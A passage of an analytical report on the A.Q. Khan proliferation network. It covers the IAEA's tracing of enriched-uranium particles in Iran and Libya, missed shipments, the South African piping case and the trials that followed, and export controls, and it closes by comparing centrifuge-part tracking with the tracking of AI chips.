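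IAEA inspectors took swipe samples at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz between March and June 2003. The agency routinely samples a plant before any uranium arrives so that it has a baseline for later comparison. Samples from the plant's chemical traps, which catch uranium left in the gas lines, contained highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the agency told Iran of this on 11 June. Iran did not put uranium hexafluoride (UF6) into its first centrifuge there until 25 June, so the particles could not have come from the plant's declared operation.

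The second site was a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which belonged to Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran acknowledged making centrifuge parts there. It kept inspectors out of the workshop in February 2003, refused to let them take swipes in March and agreed in August. By then it had renovated one of the buildings and moved equipment elsewhere. Iranian officials said they were turning a storehouse into a laboratory, but the IAEA later concluded that they had done it to hide the use of nuclear material. The August swipes still contained both HEU and LEU, and the IAEA presented the results to Iran on 16 September.

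Early reports gave different enrichment levels. In March 2004 the New York Times put the highest at 90 percent U-235, and a diplomat close to the agency told AFP that it was "up to 80 percent", according to Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran*. That November the agency gave a maximum of about 70 percent, with groups of particles around 36 and 54 percent.

### Two explanations

The American explanation for the particles was that Iran had enriched uranium in secret. In June 2003 a State Department official suggested to Arms Control Today that Iran might have tested centrifuges with UF6 it had imported from China in 1991. Iran had blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms of that UF6, but in October it admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002, with up to 19 machines.

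Iran still maintained that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent and that the HEU had come on imported parts. The small size of its tests does not prove this. Nineteen centrifuges could not have made a useful quantity of HEU, but a tiny amount would have been enough to leave a few particles. The agency's spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, had warned that August against "jumping to conclusions", according to PBS (2003).

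If Iran had made HEU from natural uranium, it would also have made far more depleted uranium than HEU, and HEU particles should have turned up as readily on Iranian-made parts as on foreign ones. If the HEU had come from abroad, it should have been concentrated on the imported parts and resembled uranium from the country that made those parts.

In October 2003 Iran gave the agency a list of its imported and domestic parts and marked the batches that it blamed for the contamination. Inspectors then sampled all the major parts and much of the manufacturing equipment. They had collected about 300 samples by November 2004, when the agency published its main findings. The table lists those findings and what each one suggests.

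| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Iranian-made parts carried mostly LEU; imported parts carried both LEU and HEU | The HEU came with the imports |
| Imported parts and the Kalaye workshop had particles of up to about 70%, but practically no depleted uranium | Iran did not make the HEU there from natural uranium |
| Particles of about 54% were numerous on imported parts and on rotors assembled from them | These came with the imports |
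| Particles of about 54% were in the Natanz traps before the plant started | They arrived with the machines, or Iran had used the equipment earlier |
| Particles of about 36% were mainly in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines that had stood in the workshop | A separate source |
| Many particles had raised U-236; so did some from a possible country of origin, but at a different level | Recycled uranium, and an incomplete match |

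The first three findings favour Iran's account. The lack of depleted uranium also fits parts that had been used in the upper stages of a foreign plant, where the gas is already enriched. The agency thought the Iranian-made parts might have picked up their LEU from quality-control equipment that technicians had also used on imported parts. An unnamed official quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* similarly said Iran had moved so much contaminated equipment that inspectors should expect to find particles at other sites too. Particles at a new site were therefore less useful as evidence, since they could have come from equipment moved there.

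The 36 percent particles were harder to explain. At Kalaye they outnumbered particles of any other enrichment level. The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran’s Nuclear Disclosure* quoted an agency report saying that the contamination in one room "suggests the presence of more than just trace quantities". In 2004 the agency's board asked Iran to explain "a cluster of 36% HEU particles" (IAEA 2004). Inspectors also found 36 percent particles at another company, Farayand Technique, but these were on balancing machines that Iran had moved there from Kalaye.

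In November 2004 the IAEA concluded that the data "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's statement that much of the contamination came from abroad. Information from the state that had supplied most of the P-1 parts suggested that not all the HEU particles had come from that country. The agency was still considering three other possibilities: secret enrichment in Iran, undeclared imports of uranium, and contaminated equipment from a supplier it did not know about.

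### The same contamination in Libya

By then inspectors had found enriched uranium on centrifuge parts in Libya, which had bought from the same network but had never completed a cascade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004), published that May, records LEU and HEU on the floor of the L-1 test area, centrifuge parts, the remains of crashed rotors, the equipment for feeding and withdrawing gas, and a mass spectrometer. The two complete L-2 centrifuges and some of the L-2 parts also carried HEU.

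Libya said it had never put uranium into any of these machines. The unopened boxes of L-2 parts are some of the best support for that, since Libya could not have contaminated those parts by running them. The parts left over from Libya's own centrifuge project in the 1980s, which had not involved the network, had no uranium on them. At least one of the L-1 casings had been in use in the supplier state until 1987, and most of the particles had a U-236 content similar to that of uranium in that state.

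The agency still had to consider another possible source, a contaminated mass spectrometer. A foreign expert had brought two of these instruments to Libya in the early 1980s to support the first centrifuge project, and the contaminated one might have been used elsewhere before it arrived. Such instruments can carry particles from uranium they analysed years earlier. That could explain particles on the instrument and perhaps on the floor around it, but it is a poor explanation for HEU on L-2 parts that Libya had not unpacked.

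Libya's case shows that parts from the Khan network could carry HEU into a country that had not enriched any uranium, so Iran's explanation was at least plausible. It does not show that every particle in Iran arrived this way, because the two countries received different shipments and Iran had run UF6 through centrifuges, whereas Libya said it had not.

### The parts from Pakistan

The agency needed reference samples to take the investigation further. Pakistan had at first taken swipes itself and shared the data. In August 2004 an IAEA update on Libya under the same title (2004) said the investigation could be completed only if the agency was allowed to take its own swipes where the contamination might have originated. In November the agency reported a similar request concerning Iran and said it expected to agree on the arrangements soon. Both reports referred to Pakistan only as the state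 where most of the parts had originated.

Pakistan eventually sent centrifuge components and uranium samples by air to Vienna and handed them over at the agency's main laboratory, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Receives Pakistani Centrifuge Components, Uranium Samples* (2005). Goldschmidt (2005), then the agency's head of safeguards, told its board in June that the components had arrived on 21 May from "another Member State" and that analysing the swipes would take about two months. The agency's Safeguards Analytical Laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, did the analysis. Dawn reported that the agency discussed the findings with Pakistani officials in August and planned a further review with independent experts before reporting to the board.

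The result leaked that month. A senior Western diplomat said the tests had traced the HEU on centrifuge parts to imported equipment, according to the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005). The agency's own report followed in September, and the Arms Control Association summarised it as finding that "most" of the HEU particles came from parts Iran had secretly imported from Pakistan through Khan's network.

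ElBaradei was more cautious in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, saying that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's statements about the foreign origin of most of the HEU. In November 2004 the agency had said the same about "much" of the contamination, including LEU. The new conclusion covered a larger share, but only of the highly enriched particles. The agency did not say in either case that it had proved where the particles came from.

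The agency reached a firmer conclusion about Libya from the same components. Its 2008 report drew on the Seibersdorf analysis, further information from Pakistan and additional swipes. It judged Libya's statement that the contamination came from foreign equipment "consistent" with the agency's findings, the stronger of the IAEA's two grades. This is probably partly because Libya had surrendered its machines and had no reason to hide an enrichment programme it had already confessed to. Iran still had its programme, and Pakistan's parts did not explain all the particles found there.

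### The particles left over

The IAEA had no definite conclusion about the LEU or the rest of the HEU. It was still analysing both in November 2005, and in early 2006 it reported that the investigation was continuing (IAEA, 2006).

Iran's own tests might explain some of the LEU, but if Iran described them truthfully, they could explain only particles enriched to 1.2 percent or less. In February 2005, a diplomat close to the agency told AFP that the "LEU issue will probably never be solved" (Lewis 2005). That may have been too pessimistic at the time, since the Pakistani parts had not yet arrived, but the parts did not solve the issue either.

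A possible explanation for the 36 percent particles came from outside the agency. Radio Farda, citing the Washington Post, reported that they may have come from Russian equipment that Pakistan bought second-hand years earlier and Khan later sold to Iran. Michael Levi of the Brookings Institution told the Post that only Russia produced uranium enriched to that level, and that the puzzle had been how it reached Iran. Contaminated Russian equipment would explain why the particles were concentrated in one room, where a single item could have stood, and why they did not match Pakistan's own uranium. However, the explanation depends on two earlier sales that the published evidence did not document.

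The agency also tried to trace the parts' route. Iran said that the network had stored them in another country in the mid-1990s, but swipe samples that inspectors took there showed no trace of nuclear material. This only slightly weakens Iran's account, because the parts could have stayed in their packaging, and any dust could have disappeared over the roughly ten years before the inspection. But it left the agency with no physical evidence from the middle of the journey.

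The agency acknowledged that it might never reach a firm conclusion about all the particles. It put more effort into establishing when Iran had worked on its P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, using purchase records and interviews with people who had dealt with the network. Records showing what Iran had bought and when could rule out some explanations for the particles that laboratory analysis could not.

### Evidence for the supply link, and one charge fewer

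In February 2003 Iran had described its enrichment programme as indigenous and based on published information. It could not maintain this claim while also blaming foreign parts for the HEU, and by August it had acknowledged receiving drawings and parts through foreign intermediaries. Iran would have had to admit much of this anyway, because inspectors had recognised the design of the machines, but its explanation for the HEU also depended on the foreign purchases.

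The match between the particles and the Pakistani components was physical evidence for the sales described by Iran and members of the network, and it did not depend on their honesty. It also suggests that Iran received used equipment, or at least parts that had been near it, since a newly machined part would not normally carry HEU. That fits the account of the network selling off P-1 centrifuges that Pakistan had retired.

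The same match weakened the American allegation that Iran had produced the material. HEU made in Iran would have been the most direct evidence of an attempt to make bomb fuel, but after September 2005 most of the particles no longer supported that charge. There was still other evidence against Iran, which had tested centrifuges with undeclared UF6, concealed the work at Kalaye and given the agency incorrect accounts of its programme. The match also could not rule out secret enrichment at a site that inspectors had not sampled.

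### Why the agency needed Pakistan

Pakistan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had no right to enter its enrichment plants. Uranium from those plants could reveal details of Pakistan's weapons programme, so its government had a good reason to refuse to help. But it had already publicly blamed Khan for the sales, so the components would confirm little that it still denied. ElBaradei attributed the progress on the highly enriched uranium to "the active cooperation of Pakistan".

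Pakistan selected the components that the agency tested, so the evidence was weaker than if the agency had chosen them itself where they had been used. A mismatch would not have shown whether Iran was lying or Pakistan had sent the wrong parts. A match is more informative, because unrelated parts would be unlikely to carry the same combination of isotopes. Pakistan had exchanged laboratory results with the agency beforehand, so in theory it could have chosen parts that would match, but it had no obvious reason to help Iran by doing so.

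The agency had the same difficulty with the particles enriched to 36 percent. To test the Russian explanation, it would have needed samples of Russian uranium or the second-hand equipment itself. Libya's UF6 was also hard to trace, because the agency had no sample from the suspected North Korean plant.

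## What the operation missed, and the controls that followed

### How long detection took

The seizure at Taranto came about 16 years after Khan first sold centrifuge technology to Iran and almost 20 years after he first offered it to Libya, in January 1984. Libya turned him down, and an offer leaves nothing to find in a port or a factory, so supply-chain monitoring is better judged from January 1991, when Libya's first components arrived. In April 2000, nine years and three months later, British analysts concluded that Libya was probably a customer. Another three and a half years passed before anyone stopped a cargo.

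The warning about Libya still came early enough to be useful, since Libya had no L-2 rotors and very little UF6 when it gave up its programme. The method worked less well for Iran. As far as the public record shows, an opposition group and IAEA inspectors exposed Iran's enrichment plant, about 15 years after Khan's first sale.

### What got through

The table lists the main deliveries that nobody stopped and the likely reason in each case.

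| What got through | When | Time before the seizure | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings and a few centrifuge parts for Iran | 1987 | About 16 years | Lack of information |
| First L-1 drawings and parts for Libya | January 1991 | 12 years 9 months | Lack of information |
| Used centrifuges for Iran | 1994–1996 | 7 to 9 years | Lack of information |
| 20 L-1 centrifuges for Libya and most parts for 200 more | From June 1997 | Over 6 years | Lack of information |
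| Two L-2 centrifuges and the UF6 | September 2000, February 2001 | About 3 years | Unclear: the services suspected Libya, but may not have known of these shipments |
| Bomb drawings | Late 2001 or early 2002 | Under 2 years | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Three consignments from SCOPE | From December 2002 | Up to 10 months | Probably a choice to wait |
| A container of Turkish-made parts on the BBC China | October 2003 | None (same ship) | Lack of information |

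The services could hardly have stopped the early deliveries, because in the 1990s they had only scattered clues that Khan was selling. But Albright and Rietz report that the Tinners, who were part of the network, admitted they knew as early as 1998 or 1999 that they were helping Libya's weapons programme, and they told no government at the time.

The evidence that a miss was deliberate is strongest for the SCOPE consignments, because British intelligence had known of a production site in Malaysia for nine months before the first consignment left, and ministers had chosen to wait. But the services may not have known the date or route of each consignment.

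Missing the Turkish parts was a clearer intelligence failure. An expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation told Reuters that the parts in the missed container had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai, according to Business Recorder (2004). Albright called the episode an example of the "failure of export controls". A diplomat warned that other goods Libya had ordered before December 2003 might still be on their way.

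### The plant in South Africa

The largest item the operation missed was a two-storey system of steel pipes, pumps, valves and gauges, which never left the factory. It would have fed UF6 into Libya's centrifuges, linked them together and drawn off the enriched gas. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed its history from court records, factory papers and interviews.

At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked the German engineer Gerhard Wisser whether his South African company could make pipework for an unnamed client. Wisser no longer made pipework, but he was going through an expensive divorce and Tahir offered him $1 million to find someone who did. Tahir said the pipes were for a refinery in the Emirates. Wisser later told police that he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that".

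Wisser chose Johan Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s and now owned Tradefin, an engineering company in Vanderbijlpark, outside Johannesburg. A few weeks later Wisser took Meyer to Dubai, but Tahir refused to meet him and told Wisser to pass on any payment requests by telephone.

Work began early in 2000. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer his colleague Daniel Geiges to improve them. That November, the network sent Tradefin a flow-forming machine for making rotors, but Meyer could not get the special steel needed in South Africa and returned the machine to Dubai in December 2001. American investigators later found it in Libya.

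Meyer built the system in an open part of his factory, where any visitor could see it. He hardly needed to hide it, because a visitor would have had to know what the piping of a centrifuge plant looked like to recognise it. He admitted that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said Meyer did not know which country would receive it.

By May 2003 the system was complete. Two Arab visitors who said they were Egyptian spent a week inspecting it. Libya later told the IAEA that its engineers had visited another African country, and these were probably the same people. After the inspection, workers photographed the system, took it apart and packed it into 11 containers in the order the buyer would need to unpack it. Soon afterwards Meyer received another payment. Alarmed, he told Wisser that it had come from Libya.

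The head of South Africa's counter-proliferation office put the equipment at 200 tons and about $33 million, almost ten times the value of SCOPE's contract. The newspaper wrote that the equipment would serve 1,000 centrifuges, but Libya told the IAEA that the equipment its engineers had studied was for 10,000, and the South African court papers describe a design with 5,832. The newspaper's figure, from the first months of the investigation, is probably too low, unless it refers to only one part of the plant.

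### How the police found it

American investigators in Libya traced the flow-forming machine to Tradefin, and in December 2003 the United States asked South Africa to investigate the company. The police found only the papers showing that the machine had arrived and left. The 11 containers stayed stacked in a corner of the factory for another eight months.

The enquiry alarmed Wisser, who urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings in "an Easter bonfire". Meyer was unwilling to destroy something that belonged to a client, and his lawyer said Meyer thought of it as "a work of art". If he had taken Wisser's advice, the investigators would have lost most of their evidence.

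On 30 August 2004 the IAEA reported that it was still looking for a consignment of UF6 equipment that Libya had been due to receive. Two days later, South African police searched Tradefin and found the containers, along with five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs, and a videotape showing the inside of Khan's laboratory. Police also searched the office of Gotthard Lerch, the German supplier, near Zurich that day.

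It is hard to say how much of this delay was deliberate. Albright and Rietz mention an invoice from one of the Tinners' companies to the South African branch of the network, which had ordered 1,500 valves. The family had a contract with the CIA from June 2003, so the agency could have learned of the branch before the BBC China sailed. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) also cites press reports that American and German intelligence uncovered the plan to export the piping. But the American request in December led the police to only one machine, which suggests that the Americans knew the company's name but not what was in its workshop. Tahir may also have misled investigators, since he told the Malaysian police that Lerch had failed to get the pipes. The delay most likely came from a lack of information until December 2003, followed by a slow search.

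### The trials

Police arrested Meyer the day after the search, and prosecutors dropped the charges in return for his evidence against Wisser and Geiges. Both men claimed the system was for purifying water.

Abdul Minty, who chaired South Africa's non-proliferation council, described the case to the IAEA's board in *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network* (2007). Investigators matched the equipment to entries on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List, which largely discredited the water story. They also found that the defendants had supplied Pakistan between 1986 and 1995. Prosecutors brought ten charges, six concerning Libya and four concerning Pakistan.

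Wisser pleaded guilty to seven of them in September 2007. The South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007) lists the offences. Besides the Libyan work, he had made three autoclaves (heated vessels that turn solid UF6 into gas) for Pakistan and had forged order forms to obtain German vacuum equipment. He received a fully suspended 18-year prison sentence and three years of supervision outside prison, and gave up €2.8 million and 6 million rand. He also had to tell the authorities what he knew about the network. Officials said he would go to prison for about ten years if he held anything back, according to BASIC's *Singing about Dr Khan in South Africa*.

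Geiges, who was seriously ill with cancer, pleaded guilty in February 2008 and received a suspended 13-year sentence, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008). The two pleas prevented a public trial that could have lasted three years. The newspaper, which had gone to court to keep the hearings open, reported in *Nuclear traffic web stays secret* (2008) that Iran was a customer the prosecutors would not name. This claim is weak because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and the council had already named Libya and Pakistan in the published charges.

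Lerch's case took four years. Swiss police arrested him in November 2004 and handed him over to Germany the following June. His first trial, in Mannheim, stopped in July 2006. US Embassy Berlin (2007) attributed this to a dispute over jurisdiction and to unanswered requests for evidence from four countries. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* reports instead that the court found the government had withheld documents.

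At the second trial, in Stuttgart, the main difficulty was again getting help from foreign governments. A 2008 cable from the US Consulate in Frankfurt, *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal*, reports that German prosecutors had sent 15 requests for help and that only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded properly. A prosecutor told the consulate that South Africa's refusal was especially damaging because much of the evidence was there. A year earlier, Minty had complained to the IAEA's board that some countries "ideally placed to provide evidence" had given South Africa little or no help.

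The prosecutors settled in October 2008. Lerch admitted helping to design and produce the piping and was sentenced to five and a half years. The court credited him with 22 months of detention, took off another year because the case had taken so long, and put him on probation for the rest. He also paid €3.5 million, roughly what the network had paid him.

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. Most never faced a court, and the best-known defendants outside the Tinner family lost their profits and, at most, a little over two years of freedom. These penalties are a modest deterrent to anyone considering a similar business.

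### The chance of catching at least one shipment

A simple calculation shows why monitoring may expose a large network even if it misses most of what the network sends. Suppose the authorities catch each shipment with probability p, and that one shipment's chances do not affect another's. A single shipment gets through with probability 1 − p, and all n shipments get through with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catch is therefore

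1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each shipment independently has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is about 64 percent after 20 shipments and 95 percent after 60. A programme that needs a million parts from a dozen countries will probably need that many shipments.

But many shipments can get through before the network is discovered. At 5 percent, 19 get through on average before the first catch. A customer that needs only a few deliveries is also fairly likely to receive them all. Libya received its UF6 in two, and the chance of catching at least one of two is under 10 percent. The chance of discovering the network also depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. At 1 percent, the chance of at least one catch in 60 shipments is only 45 percent.

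Treating each shipment as an independent 5 percent chance of discovery understates the chance of detection when a service has an informant and overstates it when the service has none. Four consignments left SCOPE for Dubai, and at 5 percent each the chance of catching at least one would have been 19 percent. With an informant in the factory who could report four shipments out of five, it would have been 99.8 percent. A service without an informant does not get a fresh chance with every shipment, because the same false paperwork that hid the first will probably hide the rest. Suppose a service has a 5 percent chance of recruiting someone who reports every shipment, and detects nothing if it fails to recruit them. Each shipment still has a 5 percent chance of discovery, but the chance of discovering at least one is 5 percent whether there are 60 shipments or one.

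A service may also let a cargo pass to protect an informant, as the services may have done with the earlier SCOPE consignments. Seizing a cargo may push the network onto other routes, which lowers the chance of catching the next shipment.

To estimate p, an analyst would need to know the total number of shipments, including those nobody noticed. Libya's shipments are fairly well known because Libya confessed, but using them to estimate the method's success rate would be misleading, since Libya is in the sample partly because the method worked there. An undiscovered programme contributes no data, and neither does one that makes simple centrifuges in its own workshops.

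Even Libya's record has gaps. When Libya showed inspectors its designs for a plutonium plant, the IAEA noticed that the numbers on the two boxes holding them were not consecutive, so other boxes may be missing. Libya said it had received nothing else. About 20 years after the sale, the agency could not establish exactly what Libya had bought.

### Resolution 1540 and catch-all controls

In April 2004, less than seven months after the seizure, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every member state to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or trafficking in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and control the export, transit and re-export of related goods, with penalties for offenders.

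The resolution addressed two weaknesses that Khan had used: the lack of Malaysian controls on SCOPE's parts and the light supervision of goods passing through Dubai. The United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. Both laws took years, and their passage does not show how closely officials inspect cargo. The resolution's committee collects reports from governments but cannot punish a country that does little. The resolution focuses on private traffickers, so it has less effect on a government that buys through its own agencies.

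South Africa had non-proliferation rules in force from 1994. They did not deter Wisser, who made the autoclaves for Pakistan around that time and started the Libyan work five years later, but they let prosecutors charge him after the police found the plant. In Malaysia, the police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law.

Buyers can also get around lists of controlled goods by ordering something just outside them. In a German case over unfinished centrifuge parts for Pakistan, the defence argued that the parts were only straight pipes and so not listed goods, but the court rejected this, according to ExportControls.info. The network used a safer method at SCOPE, where it chose aluminium too weak to need a licence.

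Catch-all controls are meant to close this gap. They require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item may be for a nuclear weapons programme. Germany and the United States had such rules in the 1990s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in 2004 that its members should all have them. These controls work only if someone suspects the real purpose, so SCOPE's aluminium supplier could have complied with them if it believed the cover story.

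### Trade analysis and company reports

In 2004, the IAEA set up a small unit to study trade more systematically. Under the Additional Protocol, governments tell the agency about exports of specified nuclear equipment, and analysts can compare these reports with what the buyer's government has declared. Such comparisons would not have exposed the SCOPE shipments at the time, because Malaysia had no protocol in force.

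The unit also asks governments to encourage companies to pass on suspicious enquiries, including orders they have turned down. A refused order produces no licence application or customs record, so the company may be the only one outside the buyer's circle that knows about it. A buyer who needs rare equipment will often ask several suppliers, and matching specifications in the enquiries they report can reveal that one programme is behind them. Companies take part voluntarily, and some may prefer not to admit that a nuclear smuggler approached them.

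The South African case shows that a supplier's suspicion may make a smuggler work harder, but it does not help if a trusted agent is willing to lie. Wisser's company was the local agent of Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment that had tightened its export policy in the early 1990s after inspectors found its products in Iraq's weapons programme. Wisser's forged order forms of 1995 were for Leybold equipment, so he evidently did not expect an honest order to succeed. Meyer would not have come forward under a voluntary scheme, because he knew what he was building and wanted the contract.

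### Buying since 2003

Later cases show that buyers still approach foreign companies for centrifuge materials, and that some unknowingly deal with investigators. The US Department of Justice alleged that a man named Khaki tried to buy 20 tons of maraging steel for Iran from an American company. In March 2009 he began corresponding with an undercover agent posing as an illegal exporter. The agent told him that the company could not legally sell him the steel but offered to help export it for a fee, and Khaki allegedly asked about price and payment.

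If the allegations are true, Iran still needed foreign steel six years after the seizure, and at least one attempt to buy it failed. But prosecutions cover only the buyers who were caught. Iran has since developed at least four generations and ten models of centrifuge, according to Daniel Salisbury's RUSI commentary, so it obtained or made enough of what it needed.

Salisbury finds that no network quite like Khan's has appeared in the 20 years since the seizure. Export controls may be part of the reason. But he points out that Iran and North Korea now do their own illicit buying, using methods Khan developed in the 1970s and 1980s, which leaves a private seller fewer obvious customers. Khan was also unusual because he could offer both the technology of a working state programme and the suppliers needed to reproduce it.

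Salisbury thinks the Khan network could have a successor, most likely North Korea. North Korea has enriched uranium, tested nuclear weapons and built a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007, and it already knows how to buy from private companies abroad. If it sold centrifuges, investigators might still find the trade through those companies, but stopping it would be harder than stopping Khan. Pakistan could disown Khan and put him under house arrest, but Salisbury expects that North Korea's leaders would have approved any such sale themselves.

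## Centrifuge parts and AI chips compared as things to track

Khan's network sold parts from many workshops. Most were easy to mistake for ordinary hardware, and each was useless without about a hundred others. A few companies make AI chips in very large numbers, and a buyer can use them within days of delivery. Some of these differences help the people who track chips, and others help smugglers.

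### From design to data centre

An AI chip usually starts at a company that designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. The best known is Nvidia, and AMD, Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published by a research group that collects data on computing, describes the three main inputs:

- The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), produces nearly all of those that go into the leading American chips.
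- High-bandwidth memory stores data and feeds it to the logic die at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
- Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does most of this as well.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes an AI chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. It also estimates that TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication.

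Server builders such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo then install the chips in servers, traditionally eight per server. Nvidia also sells complete servers, but these made up about a fifth of its data-centre revenue in 2023, according to an article cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips reach their users. Some customers buy from Nvidia or a server builder, and the rest go through distributors. Only a few distributors are large, and they mostly supply resellers, which are small, numerous and spread around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. Google and Amazon make their chips mainly for their own data centres, so those chips change hands less often.

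A few factories make AI chips, and many sellers distribute them. Khan's centrifuge parts came from workshops in several countries and converged on Dubai. Investigators tracking those parts therefore did best to watch the middleman, but to track chips they would do better to start at the factory and record where each one goes.

### The machines that make the chips

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon make some of those.

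ASML (2026) reported that it sold 300 new and 27 used lithography machines in 2025. Only 44 were standard EUV machines, according to *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) by DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site that expects about 65 in 2026. In *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), Tom's Hardware reported revenue of €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each.

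An EUV machine is too big to ship whole, so ASML sends it in sections and its engineers assemble it in the customer's factory. The company then services and upgrades its machines, work that brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. It usually knows where its machines are because it keeps sending people and parts to them.

The table compares the three kinds of goods.

| Property | Centrifuge parts | AI chips | Lithography machines |
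|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Workshops and suppliers in 13 countries for Libya's order | A few designers, mostly using TSMC | ASML alone for EUV |
| Units | About 1 million parts for one order | About 10 million a year | 327 from ASML in 2025 |
| Lawful trade | Very small for finished parts, very large for the metal and machine tools | Very large | Large in value, few in number |
| Recognisable | Only to specialists | Yes, with a serial number | Yes |
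| Works on arrival | No | Yes, with power, cooling and cables | No |
| Remote use | No | Yes, through cloud services | Only by ordering chips from a foundry |
| Physical trace | Uranium particles, if uranium has touched it | Heat and electricity use, but no residue | A large factory around it |
| Useful life | Decades | About 3 to 6 years | Many years |

### Few makers, millions of chips

No workshop could make an AI chip from drawings, the way SCOPE made centrifuge casings. A secret manufacturer would need memory and packaging as well as logic dies. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value, according to Epoch AI, so an unfamiliar company asking for large amounts of either would be conspicuous. Orders for logic dies would be less revealing, because the same four companies used only about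 12 percent of advanced production and the rest went into phones, computers and other products.

Tracking American chips would leave two gaps. A country can stock up on parts before a control takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American restrictions. China also has its own chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips a quarter in 2025, though it warns against taking its error margins for Huawei literally.

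The main difficulty in tracking AI chips is that so many are sold that an order of 10,000 would not stand out. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei add up to about 7.7 million chips in the first nine months of 2025, including 3.3 million from Nvidia. At that rate, the five companies sell 10,000 chips in less than nine hours.

A missing shipment of 10,000 chips also wouldn't show up in public statistics. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped three million Blackwell-generation chips outside China. Epoch AI's model, which works from revenue and prices, gives 2.54 million. The two figures differ by 460,000, which is 46 times the size of the missing shipment, so an outsider couldn't find it by subtracting known buyers' purchases from total output. A government could ask for Nvidia's records, since the company can count its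 own sales exactly.

The main difficulty with Libya's order was recognising the parts. There was almost no lawful market for 2,208 centrifuge casings, so anyone who had recognised them would have known that something was wrong. AI chips are easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell an honest buyer from a front company.

### Serial numbers

An AI chip is far easier to identify than SCOPE's aluminium parts were. It has a model name and its own serial number, which anyone can read from the server's software once the server is switched on. An investigator who finds a diverted chip can therefore ask the manufacturer who the first buyer was, whereas the IAEA could not trace centrifuge parts this way.

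A serial number is useful only if someone has a list of where each chip should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls on dual-use goods, has figures for quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these figures cover what exporters have shipped over time, not what is in a given building today. Labels can also be faked. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had put serial-number stickers on dummy servers. Reading the number from a running machine is safer than reading it from the box, but a customs officer at a port will rarely have a running machine to check.

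### What works on arrival

Libya's L-2 parts were useless without rotors, so stopping one kind of part can delay a whole centrifuge plant. A customer who receives every part still has to assemble, balance and test the machines, which gives the authorities more time.

A server full of AI chips needs electricity, cooling and a network connection, all of which the buyer can get from ordinary suppliers. If investigators seize half a consignment, the other half still works, and a single server is enough for smaller jobs. Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly through special cables and switches. Investigators could also track sales of this networking equipment, although a smuggler could buy it and the chips from different sellers.

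The latest chips are somewhat harder to hide. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, according to Epoch AI. A rack is heavy and needs liquid cooling, so the buyer must prepare the building first, though this is still much less work than building a centrifuge cascade.

### Renting instead of smuggling

A country that wants enriched uranium has to own the centrifuges or take delivery of the uranium, but someone who wants computing power can rent it from a data centre abroad. The chips stay at their licensed location while the customer sends in data and gets back results or a trained model. No cargo crosses a border, and any document a customs officer might check is in order.

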